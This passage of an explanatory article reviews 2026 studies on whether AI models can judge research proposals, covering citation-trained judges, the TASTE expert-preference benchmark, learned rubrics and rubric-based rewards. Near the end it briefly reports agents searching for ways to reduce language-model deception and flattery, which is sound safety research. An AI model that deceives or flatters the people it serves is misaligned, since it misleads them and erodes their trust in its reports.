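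### Training a model to propose ideas

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller citation-trained model as a judge to teach other models to propose research. The model being trained reads a highly cited paper and writes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every idea with every other one, and each idea's reward is

reward = number of ideas it beats / (number of ideas − 1)

If there are eight ideas and one of them beats six others, its reward is 6/7, or about 0.86.

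Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) voted on which ideas had more potential. They preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter model's idea to the untrained version's for 81.5% of 200 papers. The same procedure still produced a win rate of 73.0% when the judge used in training had no citation training itself. Since an even contest would be 50%, training against a language model's judgments accounted for 23 of the 31.5 points above that, and citations added the other 8.5.

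Language models also did the final voting, and they may share the judge's biases. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas. The experiment therefore shows that training shifts a model's proposals toward ideas that other models rate higher. It is unknown whether those ideas would lead to better research.

### Asking experts to choose

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can identify which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Its benchmark has 92 such pairs.

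Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. It first read 93 proposals by full-time researchers and worked out what questions might have led to them. For each question it then wrote 80 new proposals, and language models helped cut these down to three. This left 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field judged them:

1. Four researchers separately scored the three proposals for a question from 1 to 5, and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong.
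2. The four split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements.
3. Each researcher revised the scores.
4. The team kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. That researcher's preference became the correct answer.
5. The team removed some pairs so that no proposal appeared more than ten times.

The filtering was necessary because the experts hardly agreed. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other discussion pair.

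| Preferences | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The final 92 pairs (estimate) | 77% |

*Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. The first four rows compare proposals written for the same question.*

Discussion did not raise agreement overall, only among people who were strongly confident afterwards, and they made fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. Talking to a colleague may help people notice when their confidence is misplaced. Of the 129 disagreements the team classified, 23% arose because the two researchers expected different experimental results, 21% because they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently, and 17% because one had misread the proposal.

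Disagreement between experts limits how well any model can do. Suppose each expert takes the majority view with probability q, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability a = q² + (1 − q)², which gives

q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

With a = 0.53, q is about 0.62, so a model that always picked the majority choice would match one expert's choice only 62% of the time. With a = 0.77, it would match 87% of the time. These figures are rough because real pairs vary in difficulty, but they show why a test based on the unfiltered choices would have been nearly useless.

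### How far below the experts the models are

Nineteen models scored between 41% and 60%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, 17 points below the estimate for experts. Its 60% is weak evidence of skill. A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would do at least that well about 4% of the time, so if all nineteen had guessed independently, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one reached 60%.

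Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time. This suggests its result was not all luck. Other models did not improve as consistently.

The experts' 77% is also uncertain. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 correct answers, so the benchmark depends heavily on one person's taste. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each. When Baig and colleagues removed the pairs containing them, the estimate for experts fell to 70% and Fable 5 scored 62%, narrowing the gap from 17 points to 8. However, researchers who had scored both proposals in a pair agreed with the correct answer 83% of the time, though Baig and colleagues could check this for only 50 pairs.

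One objection is that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. That is enough to read 280 words but not to check whether someone has already done the work, and in 9% of the disagreements one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier research. The models worked from the proposals and the marking instructions, usually wrote no more than a few thousand tokens, and had no colleague to discuss the proposals with. The benchmark therefore compares quick judgments by models with quick judgments that people had discussed, and a week's study of each proposal might change both.

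Every newer model in the test scored lower than Fable 5, including Opus 5, which is from the same company and scored 51%. A test with 92 pairs can't rank these models reliably, but it would probably have shown a large improvement if there had been one.

### What the models get wrong

The researchers were told to judge the research itself, not how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. The models were given the same instructions but often didn't follow them. On pairs written for the same question, Fable 5 agreed with the experts 31% of the time when the question was shown and 47% when it was hidden. On pairs written for different questions, it agreed with them 69% of the time when the questions were shown. There were only 18 same-question pairs, but nearly all the models did better on them when the question was hidden.

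Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible and more novel. The models' ratings of importance correlated strongly with their own overall choices (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the experts' choices (0.07 to 0.23). Their ratings of novelty correlated with the experts' choices (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with their own.

The models could therefore detect novelty, which mattered to the experts, but they gave it too little weight. A model that always chose the proposal it rated more novel might have done better. The models failed at least partly because of the standards they used to judge proposals, not because they couldn't recognize the relevant features.

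Showing models some of the researchers' past choices raised Kimi K3's score from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules about, for example, which experimental techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

### Why the two tests can disagree

GPT-5.4 predicted citations correctly for more than 80% of pairs, while its successor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48% on TASTE. Neither had special training for the task, so the gap in scores is probably due to the tests.

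A citation count combines the decisions of many people, so their individual quirks partly cancel out, as they do in the average of the 29 psychologists' ratings. Each answer in TASTE comes from one person. The citation pairs also describe research with known results, while the proposals describe only plans.

The way the team selected the proposals may matter even more. It had already used language models to remove most of the proposals that such models rate as weak. The rest would differ mainly in ways that such models don't detect or don't factor into their ratings. Similarly, height helps a great deal in getting onto a professional basketball team, but it is a weak predictor of who is the best player on it, because the players were already selected for height. A model might therefore do much better on a random sample of proposals, including bad ones.

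Testing the citation-trained judge on the pairs from TASTE would help separate these explanations. Asking experts to choose between the abstracts in the citation test would also help. If the experts often preferred the less cited paper, high scores on that test would reflect skill at predicting popularity.

### Criteria from comments in the margin

Experts who comment in the margins of a proposal often give reasons for their judgments and tie them to particular passages, whereas a choice between two proposals doesn't reveal the reason for it. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, tried to turn such comments into a *rubric*, a list of criteria for marking work.

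A language model first reads a collection of drafts with comments and proposes a list of criteria. Each criterion specifies when it applies, what concern to raise, and how it differs from similar criteria, and includes examples. The model then uses the list to predict what the reviewer wrote about each highlighted passage. A second model scores the prediction from 0 to 10 and explains any mismatch. The first model records which criteria it used, so the next revision of the list can change the ones that led to the error. This process repeats for ten rounds.

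Averaged over nine tasks, the score for predicting comments rose from 2.90 without a rubric to 4.66 with the first version of one and 4.93 after the revisions. For research proposals, it rose only from 3.00 to 3.42. All the proposal comments came from one reviewer, and scores varied enough between runs that this improvement may be due to chance.

The large gains came from tasks where a language model had written the comments from an existing rubric. Seven of the nine tasks were of this kind, and in one of them, on cybersecurity, the score rose from 1.18 to 7.43. In these tasks the method had to recover criteria that were certain to exist, but a human reviewer may not have a consistent set of criteria to recover.

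The artificial tasks did let Yoshida and colleagues compare the learned rubrics with the originals in six fields. They scored *recall* (how much of the original rubric the learned one covers) and *precision* (how well it avoids unnecessary or inappropriate criteria) from 0 to 10. Revising the rubric raised recall by 1.17 points on average and lowered precision by 0.19. Results varied widely by field: in health, recall rose by 3.80 points with almost no loss of precision, while in cybersecurity, recall hardly changed and precision fell by 1.06. A longer list of criteria can cover more of an expert's concerns but also add some that the expert doesn't have.

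The criteria for research proposals are clear and sensible. They list faults such as claims without citations, informal language, overly broad research questions, and methods that lack detail. Revision expanded the list from five items to nine, including unclear wording and literature reviews that merely list papers. But no item in the summary that Yoshida and colleagues print covers whether the answer to the research question would matter. The reviewer may have cared about this but had no single sentence to attach the comment to. Comments on passages are better for pointing out faults in a draft than for explaining why a project isn't worth starting.

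The method also receives the passages that the reviewer chose to comment on, so this test doesn't measure whether it can notice which passages have problems, which is a large part of a reviewer's skill. When a reviewer doesn't comment on a passage, a learner can't tell whether the passage was good or the reviewer was in a hurry.

### Turning expert grades into a reward

Once criteria are written down, a language model can use them to score thousands of outputs, and the scores can serve as a reward for reinforcement learning. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) describe a method from the investment company Vanguard in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. The task is to rewrite a user's question so that a search system finds the right documents. Although this differs from judging research, the method is relevant because it needs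 very little of an expert's time.

Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions and explained what made some better than others. The team turned the explanations into four criteria: whether the rewrite keeps the meaning, keeps important names and numbers, is specific, and is well formed. A language model gives each rewrite a score s of 0, 1 or 2 on every criterion, and the expert part of the reward is

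R = Σ w × s / 2

where the weights w come from the experts and add up to 1. The team checks the model's scores against grades it held back before using them in training.

Graded scores help because, as with R1-Zero, a model learns nothing from a question when all its attempts get the same reward. Under pass/fail scoring, eight attempts that each have a 10% chance of passing all get the same reward about 43% of the time, nearly always because they all fail. Graded scores can still distinguish a near miss from an attempt that is far off. In the experiment, rewards differed within 44% of groups under graded scoring, compared with 6.5% under pass/fail scoring. The right passage appeared among the top three search results up to 6% more often.

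The experts' criteria account for only part of this. The other part of the reward is also graded, and it depends on where passages containing a known answer appear in the search results. Research proposals have no known answers.

A weighted sum can also misrepresent how an expert uses the criteria. Suppose the weights are 0.4 for meaning, 0.3 for names and numbers, 0.2 for being specific and 0.1 for form. A rewrite that changes the question but is otherwise perfect gets 0.6, while one that earns half marks on every criterion gets 0.5. An expert would reject the first rewrite. The team partly guards against this by reducing the search part of the reward when a rewrite drops words or names from the original question.

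A written criterion often leaves out its threshold as well. A student told that a question is "too broad" learns what to worry about but not how broad a question can be, just as the equations for the laser's electrodes gave the shape but not the tolerance. Examples supply some of this missing detail. Written criteria can still help. On TASTE, the researchers' marking instructions raised Fable 5's score from 46% to 60% and Opus 4.8's from 40% to 55%, though GPT-5.6 Sol gained only two points.

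### Learning one researcher's taste

If experts differ in how much weight they give to importance and novelty, a single model of good taste will be wrong about many of them. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to learn the preferences of individual researchers who work on quantum algorithms.

Their system scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth. It then predicts a researcher's choice between proposals A and B from

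U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆ + adjustments

Each x is A's score minus B's on one criterion, and the system predicts A if U is positive. The weights are the researcher's own, and the adjustments are rules for particular circumstances. Apart from these rules, the formula is the kind Goldberg fitted to psychologists' judgments.

Suppose proposal A is 2 points more novel than B but 1 point less general, and the two are otherwise equal. A researcher with weights of 0.5 for novelty and 0.2 for generality gets U = 0.8 and chooses A. One with weights of 0.2 and 0.6 gets U = −0.2 and chooses B, even though both rate the proposals identically. In the study, two researchers did make opposite choices on the same pairs, so any model that ignored who was choosing had to mispredict one researcher's choice on each of those pairs.

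Seven researchers each made 15 choices for training and 10 for testing. The score gave more weight to choices the researcher was sure about, and a score of 1 meant predicting every choice correctly in both orders. The system scored 0.693, and the best competing method scored 0.642. But the system scored 0.680 before it had seen any of a researcher's choices, so training on those choices added 0.013, or roughly one test choice in 70.

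The general model was therefore nearly as good as the personal one for this group. Fifteen choices may be too few to learn six weights and a set of exceptions, or these researchers may have had mostly similar tastes. When Fan and colleagues started from Tong's citation-trained judge instead of their own general model, the final score was 0.644, so citations were a less useful starting point.

The general model was built partly with information that nobody has when judging a proposal. During training, a "teacher" model is given the results of the research and others' assessments of it. It uses these to improve the marking guide of a "student" model, which is given only the proposal. A screening step rejects changes to the guide that would reveal the outcome, because the student won't have that information when judging new proposals. In one test, the student matched the reference choices 67%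 of the time when the teacher had hindsight and 53% when it did not. A panel of language models made the reference choices, also with hindsight, so the test shows that the student learned to predict the panel's choices, but not necessarily to judge proposals correctly.

A trial with 20 researchers from several fields measured how they engaged with proposals, from opening one to adopting it. When the personalized system and a simpler one ranked proposals differently, the researchers engaged more with the personalized system's proposal in 68% of the comparisons that had a winner. This measure is closer to a real research decision than a choice on a screen, though opening a proposal takes very little effort.

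### Research that can and cannot be checked

Models that lead standard benchmarks can still do badly on open-ended tasks. Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance on TASTE. The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of the six lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

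But TASTE is weaker evidence for such a gap than its scores suggest. Experts agree only 53% of the time before filtering, so a low score may come from unreliable answers as well as from poor judgment by the model. The lack of reliable answers makes open-ended work hard both to measure and to train on.

AI can also do useful research without being good at judging proposals, if it can test them. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported an experiment in which AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in language models, such as deception and flattery. Public benchmarks measure all ten, so the agents could check whether a method worked. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. An agent that can easily run a hundred experiments can succeed even if many of its initial ideas are bad. Someone choosing a single four-month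 project, with no agreed way to measure its success, has to rely much more on judgment.
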